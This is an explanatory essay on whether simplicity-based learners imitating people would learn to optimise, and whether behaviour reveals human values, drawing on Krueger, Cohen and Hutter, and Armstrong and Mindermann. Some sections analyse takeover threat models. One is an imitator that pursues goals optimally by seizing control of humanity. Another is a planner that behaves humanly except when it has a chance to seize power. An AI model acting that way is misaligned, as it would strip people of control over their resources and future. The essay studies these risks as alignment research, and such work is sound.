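By the crossover formula, the shortest program includes the list of mistakes after about 1,000 moves, or roughly one visit to each cell. If the mistakes follow a rule, the program includes them much sooner. For example, if a 40-bit rule such as "turn left at every fork in the northern half" generated all 50 wrong turns, the program would include it after about 110 moves.

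Before the crossover, then, compression removes the person's mistakes and keeps their skill. This improves behaviour only if the learner always takes the most probable move, in which case it navigates perfectly. If it samples from its forecast, it makes as many wrong turns as the person, but in random cells.

The maze example also understates how complex people are, because it treats the person as a perfect planner with a list of exceptions. Chess suggests a much larger gap in complexity between optimal and human behaviour. A program for perfect chess needs only the rules and a loop that searches every line of play to the end. It would never finish on a real computer, but Kolmogorov complexity doesn't count running time. A grandmaster's judgement of positions, learned from thousands of games, presumably takes far more bits to write down. So "play chess perfectly" is very likely a simpler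 policy than "play chess as this grandmaster would", and the same probably holds for many goals that are easy to state.

### Krueger's argument that an imitator may learn to optimise

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises a worry about imitation based on this gap. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model with a preference for simplicity should learn something close to the human planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, and a slightly wrong planner might pursue the wrong things and be dangerous. In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited number of steps ahead, or cares only up to a point about getting more of something, and the model might learn the planning without the limit.

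Krueger was tentative. He acknowledged that the errors might be harmless and that designers could restrict the model to rule out planners. He later said he was less worried about human-like planning with a slightly wrong goal than about superhuman planning, which he thought was simpler under most reasonable priors.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, recast the worry as an argument in four steps:

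1. "Achieve X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point, the simplest description of some of the recorded human actions will probably be that they achieve X optimally.
3. In similar situations, the imitator will then pursue X optimally instead of as a human would.
4. The optimal way to achieve X typically involves taking control of humanity and using all available resources to make sure of X.

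The chess example supports the first step. In the maze, something like the second step holds for the first thousand moves, although the leading program has to allow for random errors.

Krueger's own example saves far fewer bits than perfect chess does. A limit on how far ahead someone plans might take 10 bits to state, so a program without it starts 10 bits shorter. Suppose removing the limit changes one recorded decision in a hundred, and each change takes five extra bits to correct. That adds an average of 0.05 bits per action, which cancels the saving after about 200 actions. The unlimited planner can remain the shorter explanation only if the limit hardly ever affected what the person did. That could happen in a record of short, everyday tasks, where planning 10 steps ahead leads to the same choice as planning 10,000 steps ahead.

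### Cohen and Hutter's reply

Cohen and Hutter reject the second and third steps. They argue that an imitator clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, and that its training rewards it for doing so. Their argument resembles a familiar objection to fears about AI, that a system that clever should be able to work out what we want. They think the familiar objection fails for reinforcement learners, which choose actions to get reward regardless of what they understand about our wishes.

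They respond to the third step by pointing out that a predictor has to model the whole dataset. Even if every recorded action in a few contexts happened to be optimal, a program that switched to optimal planning there and acted like a human everywhere else would be "curiously cumbersome". Suppose the switch takes 110 bits to pick out the context, state the goal and call a planner, and the person acts optimally 99% of the time in that context. The switch then saves about 0.0145 bits on each optimal action, so it shortens the total description only after around 7,600 optimal actions in a row. The chance of such a run is about $2^{-110}$. If the person always acts optimally in that context, the person's own policy already predicts this with certainty, and the switch saves nothing.

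This count includes both a complete model of the person and the switch. A switch could instead replace part of that model, which might make the whole program shorter.

No switch would be needed if every action in the dataset were optimal, but Cohen and Hutter argue that it is unclear how anyone would assemble such a dataset, because people generally can't recognise optimal actions.

Their objection to the second step seems stronger to this side of the debate, since it concerns what "optimal" means. In the fourth step, optimal action means taking over the world to guarantee the goal, and no human has acted that way. Someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is trying hard, but is easy to tell apart from a planner that would first seize every resource that might improve the paper. Cohen and Hutter say the argument assumes ordinary competence when it claims that the optimiser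 fits the record, but unlimited optimisation when it predicts what the imitator will do.

Adding noise to the unlimited optimiser doesn't make it a good explanation of the person's behaviour. If its preferred action almost never matches the person's, it can fit the record only by giving nearly all the probability to other actions, so it predicts little better than random choice. In the earlier example of a person with an 8,000-bit policy, random choice lost 2.5 bits per action. At that rate, even a program of length zero would lose its 8,000-bit advantage after 3,200 actions.

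Krueger thought it was a very good point that human behaviour rules out such planners, though he hadn't decided how conclusive it was. He was also thinking of a different learner, closer to a neural network than to a Bayesian predictor. Such a network might discover planning suddenly and add the human limits only later, leaving a dangerous period in between. The nearest equivalent for the ideal predictor is the period before the crossover, which is short if the optimiser's actions keep differing from the person's.

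Cohen and Hutter consider another version of the worry, which they don't attribute to Krueger. Two programs may differ by only a small edit, so a messy learner might settle on the wrong one. They reply that training scores a program on its own predictions, however close it is to a better program, and that an advanced algorithm would probably make the edit. Their reply works if the recorded actions distinguish the two programs. But a planner that acted like the person except when it had a real chance to seize power could fit a record with no such chance.

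### Games that people already play perfectly

Noughts and crosses is a good test of the reply, because a careful adult never loses and a short program can search the whole game. People can check which moves are optimal, so it is easy to assemble an optimal dataset. The same is true of chess endgames with seven pieces or fewer, where databases give the result of perfect play. A researcher could keep only the perfect moves from a collection of human endgames, and an imitator trained on those moves might learn to play endgames better than any of the people in the collection.

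In noughts and crosses, switching to optimal planning could replace the code for the person's rules of thumb. Suppose that code takes 600 bits, while the rules of the game plus an exhaustive search take 300. If the person never makes a losing move, a model that searches the game tree here and imitates the person elsewhere may well be shorter than one that imitates the person throughout. Cohen and Hutter's objection that such a model is cumbersome holds if the person plays by general reasoning that the model needs anyway, but not if imitating their play takes separate code.

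But perfect play doesn't always determine the move. All nine opening moves in noughts and crosses lead to a draw with best play, so an optimal player has no reason to prefer one. If the program spreads its probability evenly, it needs about 3.2 bits to encode each opening. If a person always starts in the centre, adding a 60-bit statement of that habit makes the total description shorter after 19 games. The shortest description then combines perfect search with the person's preferences among equally good moves. An imitator that uses it will play perfectly and still have a recognisable style.

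Optimal play of this kind is not dangerous, because the program searches only board positions and outputs only a square. A program that tries to win by any means, such as distracting or bribing the opponent, needs a model of the world beyond the board. A model of human behaviour may already contain one, so the extra length could be small. The record of games would still be evidence against such a program, because games between careful adults end in draws, and a planner trying to win by any means would often have done something else instead of playing on to a draw.

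### Three hypotheses with the same goal

Arguments about optimality and imitation often run together three explanations that share a goal and differ in the planner:

- A human planner pursues the goal with the person's actual habits, beliefs and blind spots.
- An optimal planner always takes the best available action.
- A noisily optimal planner usually takes the best action and makes costly errors less often than cheap ones.

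The usual formula for the noisily optimal planner gives action $a$ the probability

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

where $Q(a)$ is the expected total reward after taking $a$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliable the planner is. At zero it chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the optimal planner. A closely related rule comes out of maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described as the most popular way to infer rewards at the time.

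Suppose someone wants to get to work quickly. Route A takes 30 minutes and route B takes 35, but the person wrongly believes that B is faster and takes it every morning. A model of the human planner predicts this choice. The optimal planner predicts A, so the person's first trip on B rules it out. The noisily optimal planner, with $\beta$ at 0.2 per minute, gives B a probability of 27%.

Changing $\beta$ doesn't help much, because it only adjusts how random the errors are, and this mistake is the same every day. No non-negative value makes the slower route more probable than the faster one, so B's probability is never above 50% and each morning's choice takes at least one bit to encode. If the false belief takes 40 bits to state, including it saves at least as many bits as it adds within 40 mornings.

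The noisily optimal planner is also the best candidate for a program that looks human in everyday matters and optimises when the stakes are high. At the same $\beta$, it would miss a route that saved a full hour only about once in 160,000 mornings. An imitator that had learned it from small decisions could therefore act almost perfectly in a large one. This too can be tested against the record, if the record includes large decisions. Each time the person overlooks a route that saves an hour, encoding the choice takes about 17 bits, and people do overlook large gains, sometimes for years. A lower $\beta$ makes those lapses less surprising but worsens predictions wherever the person is reliable.

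A noisily optimal model that fits human data well is therefore weak evidence that an imitator will optimise. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) states the formal problem of inverse reinforcement learning as inferring a reward function from a policy computed from that function, so the method assumes a link between reward and behaviour before any data is used. If engineers then use the inferred reward in a much stronger planner, the resulting system optimises even if human-like behaviour was the shortest explanation of the data.

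## Can the shortest description of behaviour reveal what the human values?

Engineers have to separate what a person wants from how well the person pursues it before they can put the person's goals into a stronger planner. Behaviour shows only the combined result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of behaviour determines the split, and that some useless splits are about as short to describe as any split can be. They conjectured, but did not prove, that the right split takes much longer to describe.

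### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner $p$ takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the person's policy $\pi^*$ if $p(R)=\pi^*$. The learner in their setting already knows $\pi^*$ for every possible situation, including those that never came up. This is more than any real record could supply, so collecting more data would not solve the problem they find.

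Suppose someone comes home each evening either rested or tired, equally often and regardless of what they did the night before. They cook when rested and order a takeaway when tired. With two situations and two actions, there are four deterministic policies, and a reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of situation and action.

On one reading, this person wants a home-cooked meal every night but is sometimes too tired to cook. The reward is 1 for cooking and 0 for ordering, and the planner picks the better action when the person is rested but orders when they are tired, whatever the reward. On another reading, they enjoy cooking when rested and find it a chore when tired, so they always do what they want. Both pairs of reward and planner produce the same four facts about what the person does.

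Much stranger explanations also fit the behaviour. For any reward function $R$ and any policy $\pi$, some planner $p$ satisfies $p(R)=\pi$, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return $\pi$. So the person might hate cooking when rested and hate takeaways when tired, but have a planner that makes them do both anyway.

Inverse reinforcement learning already had two kinds of ambiguity, both milder than the one that arises when the person's rationality is unknown. The first is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, doesn't change which actions are best. The second arises because two reward functions may recommend the same behaviour in one environment but different behaviour in another. Watching an optimal person in enough environments tells them apart. This doesn't work when the person's rationality is unknown,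 because any behaviour the reward doesn't explain can be attributed to the planner.

A learner that optimises the wrong reward can do a lot of damage. Write $V_R(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ under $R$. The regret of a policy is the amount by which it falls short of the best one:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)=\max_{\pi'}V_R(\pi')-V_R(\pi)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use a result that Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for agents with corrupted reward signals. Whatever policy an agent follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret that any policy could suffer under any reward function. A short argument shows why. Let $M$ be that largest regret, and let $R$ be a reward function under which it occurs, so that $M$ is the gap between the best and the worst policy for $R$. Reversing the sign of every reward makes the worst policy the best. For any policy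 $\pi$,

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,R)+\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,-R)=\big(\max V_R-V_R(\pi)\big)+\big(V_R(\pi)-\min V_R\big)=M$$

At least one of the two regrets must therefore be $M/2$ or more.

In the cooking example, suppose an assistant decides each evening whether the person gets a cooked meal or a takeaway. It can lose up to 2 per evening, by choosing an action worth −1 over one worth 1. If it flips a coin, its average loss is never more than 1, and no other policy can guarantee a smaller loss. This is a worst case over all reward functions, so it doesn't measure how likely a large loss is. The limit would not apply to a learner that could show some rewards to be much more probable than others, and the obvious way to try to show this is to weight reward functions by program length.

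### Three useless pairs that are nearly as short as possible

Three ways of building a compatible pair work for any policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann call the results degenerate:

- An indifferent planner always returns $\pi^*$, and the reward is zero for everything.
- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward $R_{\pi^*}$ is 1 for doing what the person would do and 0 for anything else.
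- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is $-R_{\pi^*}$.

The table applies them to the cooking example. It also includes the reading in which tiredness keeps the person from doing what they want, and the negation of that reading. The table assumes the person does want home-cooked meals.

| Planner | Reward function | What an assistant does if it maximises this reward | Cooked meals |
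|---|---|---|---|
| Cook when rested and order when tired, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything | 0 to 100% |
| Greedy | 1 for cooking when rested or ordering when tired | Copies the person | 50% |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for cooking when rested or ordering when tired | Does the opposite of the person | 50% |
| Greedy when rested, orders when tired | 1 for cooking | Always cooks | 100% |
| Anti-greedy when rested, orders when tired | −1 for cooking | Always orders | 0% |

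Actions not mentioned have a reward of 0. All five pairs predict the person perfectly. With the greedy pair, the assistant gets its full reward by doing exactly what the person would have done, so a learner meant to infer values ends up copying behaviour.

To see why these pairs are so short, take any compatible pair $(p,R)$. Applying $p$ to $R$ gives the person's policy, so a program for the pair becomes a program for the policy with a small addition:

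$$K(\pi^*)\ \le\ K(p,R)+c_1$$

In the other direction, a program for the policy becomes a degenerate pair with another small addition. For the indifferent planner, the addition says "ignore the input and return this policy", followed by a reward function that is zero everywhere:

$$K(p_{\pi^*},0)\ \le\ K(\pi^*)+c_2$$

Combining the two gives $K(p_{\pi^*},0)\le K(p,R)+c_1+c_2$ for every compatible pair, so the indifferent pair is at most a fixed number of bits longer than the shortest one. The greedy pair needs a loop that compares the rewards of the available actions and a function that checks an action against the policy. The anti-greedy pair also needs two minus signs. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the programming language but not on the person, and the result is informative only for languages in which these operations are short.

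The reasonable pair is the one that sensible people would accept as an account of the person's wants and failings. If the person's policy takes a million bits and the additions take 50, the reasonable pair can be at most about 50 bits shorter than the indifferent pair, but there is no limit to how much longer it can be.

Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* gives a compact version of the theorem, with a fully rational planner instead of the greedy one. He says the complexity can be moved entirely into the planner or entirely into the reward, and the total doesn't seem to increase.

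This suggests limiting how much the planner and reward can differ in length. Limiting only the reward's length favours the zero reward, and limiting only the planner's length favours the greedy planner. Requiring similar lengths excludes all three degenerate pairs. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that one can divide the situations into two sets by a simple rule, then use the indifferent pair on one set and the greedy pair on the other. The choice of rule determines how the complexity is divided between planner and reward, and the resulting pair is no more sensible than the degenerate ones.

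### Reversing both signs

The reasonable pair has a rival that is harder to dismiss than the degenerate ones. For any planner $p$, define the negated planner $-p$ by $-p(R)=p(-R)$. It reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what $p$ would do. Give it the negated reward, and the two reversals cancel:

$$-p(-R)=p(R)=\pi^*$$

The negated pair is compatible whenever the original is, and it takes only a few more bits to describe. The proof works for every pair, so it holds under any definition of "reasonable". In the last row of the table, the person dislikes cooking, does what they dislike when rested and orders food when tired. An assistant that maximises the reward in that row would never cook.

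If the two minus signs add ten bits, a universal predictor gives the description without them about a thousand times the weight of the one with them. But nothing guarantees that the description without them is the original. A program can describe the same person as maximising fullness or as minimising hunger, and searching for a minimum takes no more code than searching for a maximum. If the learner then maximises whatever quantity it finds in the reward's place, the second description leads it to maximise hunger.

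Averaging over both hypotheses doesn't help either. If $R$ and $-R$ have equal weight, the expected reward of every action is $\tfrac12R-\tfrac12R=0$, so the learner has no reason to prefer one action to another.

### Is the reasonable pair really longer?

Everything so far is proved, given a language in which the basic operations are short. It shows that other pairs are only slightly longer than the reasonable pair, or shorter. To show that simplicity picks the wrong answer, Armstrong and Mindermann must also claim that the reasonable pair is much longer than the shortest, which they label a conjecture. Their arguments for it are mostly qualitative, because a formal definition of "reasonable" would already come close to solving the problem.

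Their main argument is that a reasonable planner-reward pair has to contain a lot of information about the person's biases. Every pair determines a bias function, $b$, which measures how far the person falls short of the best available action in each situation. For the indifferent and greedy pairs, $b$ is zero everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is the same at every step. For a reasonable pair, it is an enormous table. This table has to cover anchoring, for example, which is the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence a judgement. In experiments that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to include how large this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

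Since the pair yields both the policy and the bias function, its length satisfies, apart from minor terms,

$$K(p,R)\ \ge\ K(\pi^*)+K(b\mid\pi^*)$$

where $K(b\mid\pi^*)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes the bias function from the shortest program for the policy. The conjecture then amounts to saying that $K(b\mid\pi^*)$ is large. If a person has 1,000 separate habits, each of which could be a taste or a failing, and no rule sorts them, then sorting them takes 1,000 bits. The reasonable pair would start with $2^{-1000}$ times the weight of the degenerate ones, and no observation could make up the difference, because all of them predict the same actions.

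As evidence that there is no such rule, Armstrong and Mindermann point to how much people disagree. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people's answers violate the standard theory of rational choice. People differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change what people say about their own values. If the sorting depends on who does it and when, the person's policy can't determine it.

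They add that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one. Economists can derive preferences from choices by assuming that people are rational, but then every failure to reach a goal counts as evidence that the person wanted to fail. The failed search is the weakest part of the case, since a short program could exist without anyone having found it.

### The comparison with laws of physics

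One can accept every proof above and still reject the conjecture. The reasonable pair might be extremely complex and still be the shortest way to generate the person's policy. Suppose the shortest program for someone's behaviour computes what they want and passes it through a model of how they plan. Each degenerate pair must also contain a program for the policy, so even the shortest one consists of this program plus some additions, which makes it slightly longer than the reasonable pair. The argument from the bias function then fails too, because the shortest program already separates what the person wants from how they plan, and computing the bias from it takes few extra bits.

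The reply also objects that the original argument proves too much. If it showed that simplicity can't find values, it would also show that simplicity can't find the laws of physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain the history of the world by splitting it into initial conditions and laws that act on them, and this split has degenerate versions too. The initial conditions could be empty, with a single law stating that all of history happens, or they could contain all of history, with laws that do nothing. Both versions can use the shortest program for history as a component, so both are within a constant of the length of the shortest split. The true laws also contain information that the history lacks, such as what would have happened if things had started differently, and physicists haven't finished finding them after centuries of work.

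Prediction doesn't require the split, because an imitator that used the indifferent pair would predict the person as well as one that used the reasonable pair. The split does matter to a system meant to do better than the person. Physicists have no similar aim, but they too need a sensible split, between laws and initial conditions, at least when they ask what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose someone had published the launch codes for nuclear weapons. If the only law is that history happens as it did, changing the initial conditions changes nothing, and publishing the codes looks harmless.

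A better objection is that we have different evidence for the two problems. The same laws of physics apply at every moment, so a history contains countless examples of them turning one state of the world into the next. A policy is only one example of a planner's output, and we never observe the reward function the planner was given or see the same planner applied to a different one. A person's thousands of smaller goals, such as catching a train or winning an argument, might serve as repeated experiments, but we would first have to identify those goals, which is the original problem on a smaller scale.

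The comparison with physics also assumes that people contain something like a reward function. The laws of physics plausibly do work by applying a simple rule to the current state of the world, but it would be surprising if the human brain worked by maximising a stored quantity. The shortest program for a person may have dozens of interacting parts, with no natural division between what the person wants and how they pursue it. Someone would then have to decide which parts an assistant should respect and which it should improve on, because the program's length doesn't distinguish them.

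Everyday judgements offer some support for simplicity. Suppose a man says he cares about the poor but gives little, gives only when others are watching, and gives to charities that achieve nothing. He might care about the poor and have a series of unrelated lapses, or he might want people to think he cares. Both theories fit his behaviour, and most of us prefer the second because it is simpler. But in making this judgement we hold the planner roughly fixed, because we assume that people tend to get what they want. If the planner could vary freely, the theory that he wants nothing and simply behaves this way would be about as short as the theory that he wants to seem caring.

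People's remarks about their own failings don't by themselves distinguish what they want from the mistakes they make. In the formalism, speaking is an action like any other, and a complete policy includes it. If someone says "I should be exercising instead of watching television", the indifferent pair predicts this remark as well as the reasonable pair does. Treating the remark as a sincere and accurate report assumes something about the planner that behaviour alone doesn't establish.

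The conjecture is still open, and the reply gives good reason to doubt the arguments for it. But the sign-reversal argument doesn't depend on the conjecture, because even if the reasonable pair were the shortest of all, its negation would be only a few bits longer.

### Weighing agents against devices

A learner could first ask whether a system has goals at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this question into a calculation. They define a device as a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent as a goal together with a procedure for pursuing it. Newton's laws describe a thrown stone better than "the stone wants to reach the ground", which doesn't explain why the stone follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating when it is too cold" and the goal "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.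 For the Go program AlphaGo, "it wants to win at Go" is a shorter description than the network that chose its moves, which was a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers.

Orseau and colleagues build one mixture of devices and one of agents, give each mixture a starting weight of ½, and apply Bayes' rule. Their agents are nearly rational. In every situation, an agent takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability $1-\epsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\epsilon$, and the mixture averages over all values of $\epsilon$ from 0 to 1.

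The test used a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices reacted only to the cell in front and the last move, while each agent's goal was to reach one of the balloons. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability that each mixture assigned to the moves, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

| Behaviour | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
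| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turning whenever a wall is in front | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The method can find a goal behind clumsy behaviour. When the triangle took a slow route to the blue balloon, the method gave odds of about 100,000 to 1 that it was an agent. When the triangle switched balloons, the method needed a special allowance for agents that change their goals. Without it, the agent explanations scored 92.1, and the method would have classed the triangle as a device.

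The short list of goals excludes the degenerate pairs, because an agent with only four balloons to choose from can't have the goal of doing whatever the triangle does. But the indifferent pair is still present under another name, since a planner that ignores its reward is a device.

Orseau and colleagues also describe a universal version, which compares all computable devices with a simplicity-weighted pool of all reward functions. The greedy pair returns here, because the pool includes the reward for copying a given policy. As they acknowledge, an agent can also be rewritten as a device by including its planner, which adds a fixed length to the description. A deterministic device can likewise be rewritten as an agent whose goal is to do what the device does, with a slightly longer description. Behaviour can therefore favour one side over the other only to a limited extent, however much of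 it is observed. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for running time as well as length. If agents are not penalised for planning time, almost everything then looks like an agent, so they propose doubling the length penalty on goals to compensate.

The record can also fail to rule out a reversed goal. The mixture includes values of $\epsilon$ close to 1, which describe agents that nearly always act against their goal. Suppose someone has two options each evening and cooks on 90 evenings out of 100. The formula gives this record the same probability, equivalent to about 51 bits, whether they want to cook and succeed 90% of the time or want to avoid cooking and succeed 10% of the time. This is less of a problem in the grid, partly because it offers four moves. The model of an agent that avoids the best move divides its probability evenly among the other three, which adds about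 1.6 bits per step if the agent always makes the same one. Restricting $\epsilon$ to values below one half would rule out the goal of avoiding cooking, but the record doesn't justify that restriction.

### Counting skill as evidence for a goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a measure of goal-directedness that gives a reward function credit for the skill it reveals. A goal explains behaviour well if the behaviour achieves it to a degree that few other policies would match, and if the goal is short to state. In simplified form, the score of a reward function is

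$$g(R)=-\log_2\Pr_\pi\big[V_R(\pi)\ge V_R(\pi^*)\big]-K(R)$$

where $\pi$ is a policy drawn by running a random program. The calculation also requires beliefs about how the environment works.

The maze from the previous section shows how the degenerate pairs score. In the 32-by-32 maze, the target took 10 bits to name and the planner took 500. If someone navigates perfectly, a random program is most likely to do as well by containing both the goal and the planner, which has a probability of about $2^{-510}$. The goal of reaching the target therefore scores about 510 − 10 = 500. Under the zero reward, every policy does equally well, so the probability is 1 and the score is about zero. Under the reversed reward, the navigator does as badly as possible and every policy does at least as well, so the probability is again 1 and the score is below zero. The reward for copying the navigator's policy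 takes about 510 bits to state, and a random program has about a $2^{-510}$ chance of earning it in full, so the two terms cancel and the score is about zero.

This measure removes all three degenerate pairs and the reversed goal by assuming that people are good at getting what they want. However, the optimal policy for $R$ always does at least as well as the person, and a program can compute it from the goal, a planner and a model of the environment. The first term of the score is therefore at most about the combined length of those three parts, and subtracting $K(R)$ removes the length of the goal. So no goal can score more than roughly the combined length of the planner and the environment model, even if it captures everything the person cares about. A simple goal that serves many others may score as well as the full list of what the person cares about, or better. For example, if someone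 earns money to support a family, the highest-scoring goal might be to have money. A commenter on Armstrong's post proposed a similar combination of a simple reward and an effective planner, then noted that it tends to find subgoals useful for many purposes, such as maximising entropy.

The cooking example shows a different failure. If the person wants cooked meals, they succeed half the time, as often as someone who flips a coin. They therefore show no skill under the intended reward or its negation, and excel only under the reward for doing what they already do.

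### Assumptions that behaviour can't supply

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed agents that are uncertain about their own goals. Such an agent has a pool of possible utility functions rather than a fixed reward, weights each function by its probability given the history so far, and maximises expected utility. The proposal specifies how to act on these probabilities, but the designer must still supply the rule for deriving them from the history. If that rule is to prefer short planner-reward pairs that fit human behaviour, the degenerate pairs are a problem again.

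*Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design* (Sezener, 2015) argues that human values are too complex to write down by hand, and addresses that missing step with a general framework for estimating a person's values from behaviour. The theorem applies to any such framework. Unless something restricts the planner or the reward, the degenerate pairs fit the behaviour perfectly and add almost nothing to the length of the description.

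Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing restrictions normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which rewards are likely or what counts as nearly rational, and observation alone can't establish them. The theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions that don't come from observing behaviour. They mention a promising first attempt to build in such assumptions, in which a flexible planner starts out noisily rational and then adapts to a person with systematic biases.

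A commenter on Armstrong's post thought that a few obvious assumptions might be enough to infer a person's values. That morning he had picked up a knife in his kitchen and made a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this already ruled out a reward of zero and a reward that reverses his wishes, and that a large set of such examples would rule out most of the harmful candidates. Armstrong replied that ruling out particular rewards is easy, but that many of those that remain are simpler than the true one. Adding examples until only the true one is left would amount to writing it out by hand. They didn't settle the question. The sandwich is evidence against the reversed reward only if we assume that the man wasn't acting against his own wishes. Even then, it doesn't show whether ordering a takeaway when tired is a preference or a lapse.

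A person's reasoning might reveal values that their behaviour alone does not. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, kings over tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her, and he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and have worked out that he probably has the weaker hand. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. These two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, but both lead her to call. If we could read her reasoning, we could distinguish the two motives by seeing whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

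That works only if we know what the parts of her reasoning stand for. A variable labelled "probability of winning" helps if the program's labels are accurate, but neurons have no labels. Armstrong's post describes an agent whose values we can't determine even from its full program. The agent presses one button until an outside observer presses a switch, and a second button from then on. The observer may have forced it to abandon what it wanted, freed it from a duty it disliked, or changed what it enjoys. The program is only a few lines long and we know all of it, but it is consistent with all three explanations.

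Other assumptions concern the structure of values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, starts from the problem that people care about much more than their actions can show. He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a learner can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. He proposes Bayesian theory of mind models, which treat actions as the product of beliefs and desires. If someone values their health and believes smoking damages it, a learner can expect them to value not smoking, even if they smoke every day.

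In the cooking example, this assumption lets the learner treat a concern for health or money as evidence about how much the person values takeaways. It also rules out a reward that is zero everywhere, provided the learner knows at least one thing the person values. But the structure of the values doesn't determine their sign. If every value is reversed, the person dislikes health and therefore whatever preserves it, and the values support each other just as well as before. The learner needs some further evidence or assumption to establish that the person values health rather than dislikes it.

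## Does accurate prediction of a human still hold when the predictor itself acts?

The error bounds so far apply to a learner that watches while the human acts. Once the learner takes over, its actions determine what it sees next, so good forecasts no longer guarantee good behaviour. An early mistake can lead to situations the human would never have got into. The learner may also treat its own actions as evidence about the world, as if a well-informed human had chosen them.

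### One mistake can change everything that follows

Suppose an imitator gets one action in 1,000 wrong while it stays in situations the human would have been in. Its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and in the worst case every later action is wrong too. Over 100 actions, it then makes about 4.9 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if a mistake didn't affect later actions. Over 200 actions the average is about 19, because a longer run makes a first mistake more likely and leaves more actions after it. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell that gives an upper bound of $T^2\varepsilon$ on such errors, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the human's situations and $T$ is the number of actions. With a better training method and an environment that lets the imitator recover, the bound falls to $T\varepsilon$.

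Those results also assume that the environment restarts, which lets the learner gather data on its failures. Cohen and colleagues give an example where this assumption doesn't hold, in which a sales representative writes to potential clients and can't restart a relationship that has gone wrong.

For a universal predictor, we can calculate how far events may drift. Suppose the human knew nothing beyond the recorded history, and the imitator samples each action from its forecast given everything so far, including its own earlier actions. Let $P^*$ give the probabilities of whole histories over the next $T$ steps if the human acts, and $\hat P$ the probabilities if the imitator acts. The environment responds to both in the same way, so its probabilities cancel in the log-ratio:

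$$D(P^*\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}[d_t]$$

The right-hand side is the expected forecasting error that would remain if the human carried on, and the original error bound limits it. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs between the two cases by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is ten percentage points if $D$ is 0.02.

The remaining error shrinks towards zero the longer the human acts first, but we can't tell from the bound when the error is small enough to hand control to the imitator. A small divergence also gives poor protection against rare disasters. With $D$ at 0.02, the imitator could have an almost 2% chance of causing a disaster that the human would cause with a probability of one in a billion.

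### When a learner treats its own actions as evidence

The calculation fails if the human knew something the learner can't see. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two closed boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which is which always opens the right one. A learner that watches many rounds without the expert's information correctly predicts that the expert will open box 1 half the time and always find the prize.

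When the learner has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is, so it samples from its forecast of the expert's choice. Suppose it picks box 1. The expert would have picked box 1 only if the prize were there. If the learner updates on its own choice as it would on the expert's, it therefore raises its probability that the prize is in box 1 to 100%, although the true probability is still 50%.

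If the expert is fallible, the false confidence builds gradually. Suppose the expert points to the right box nine times in ten, and the learner has to point several times before anyone opens a box. The table shows how strongly the learner believes the prize is in box 1 if it happens to point there every time.

| Times it has pointed to box 1 | Belief if its actions count as evidence | Belief if they don't |
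|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% |

Each action multiplies the odds by nine and makes the learner more likely to repeat it. After pointing to box 1 once, the learner points there again with probability 82%. A learner that happened to start with box 2 would usually become just as sure of box 2.

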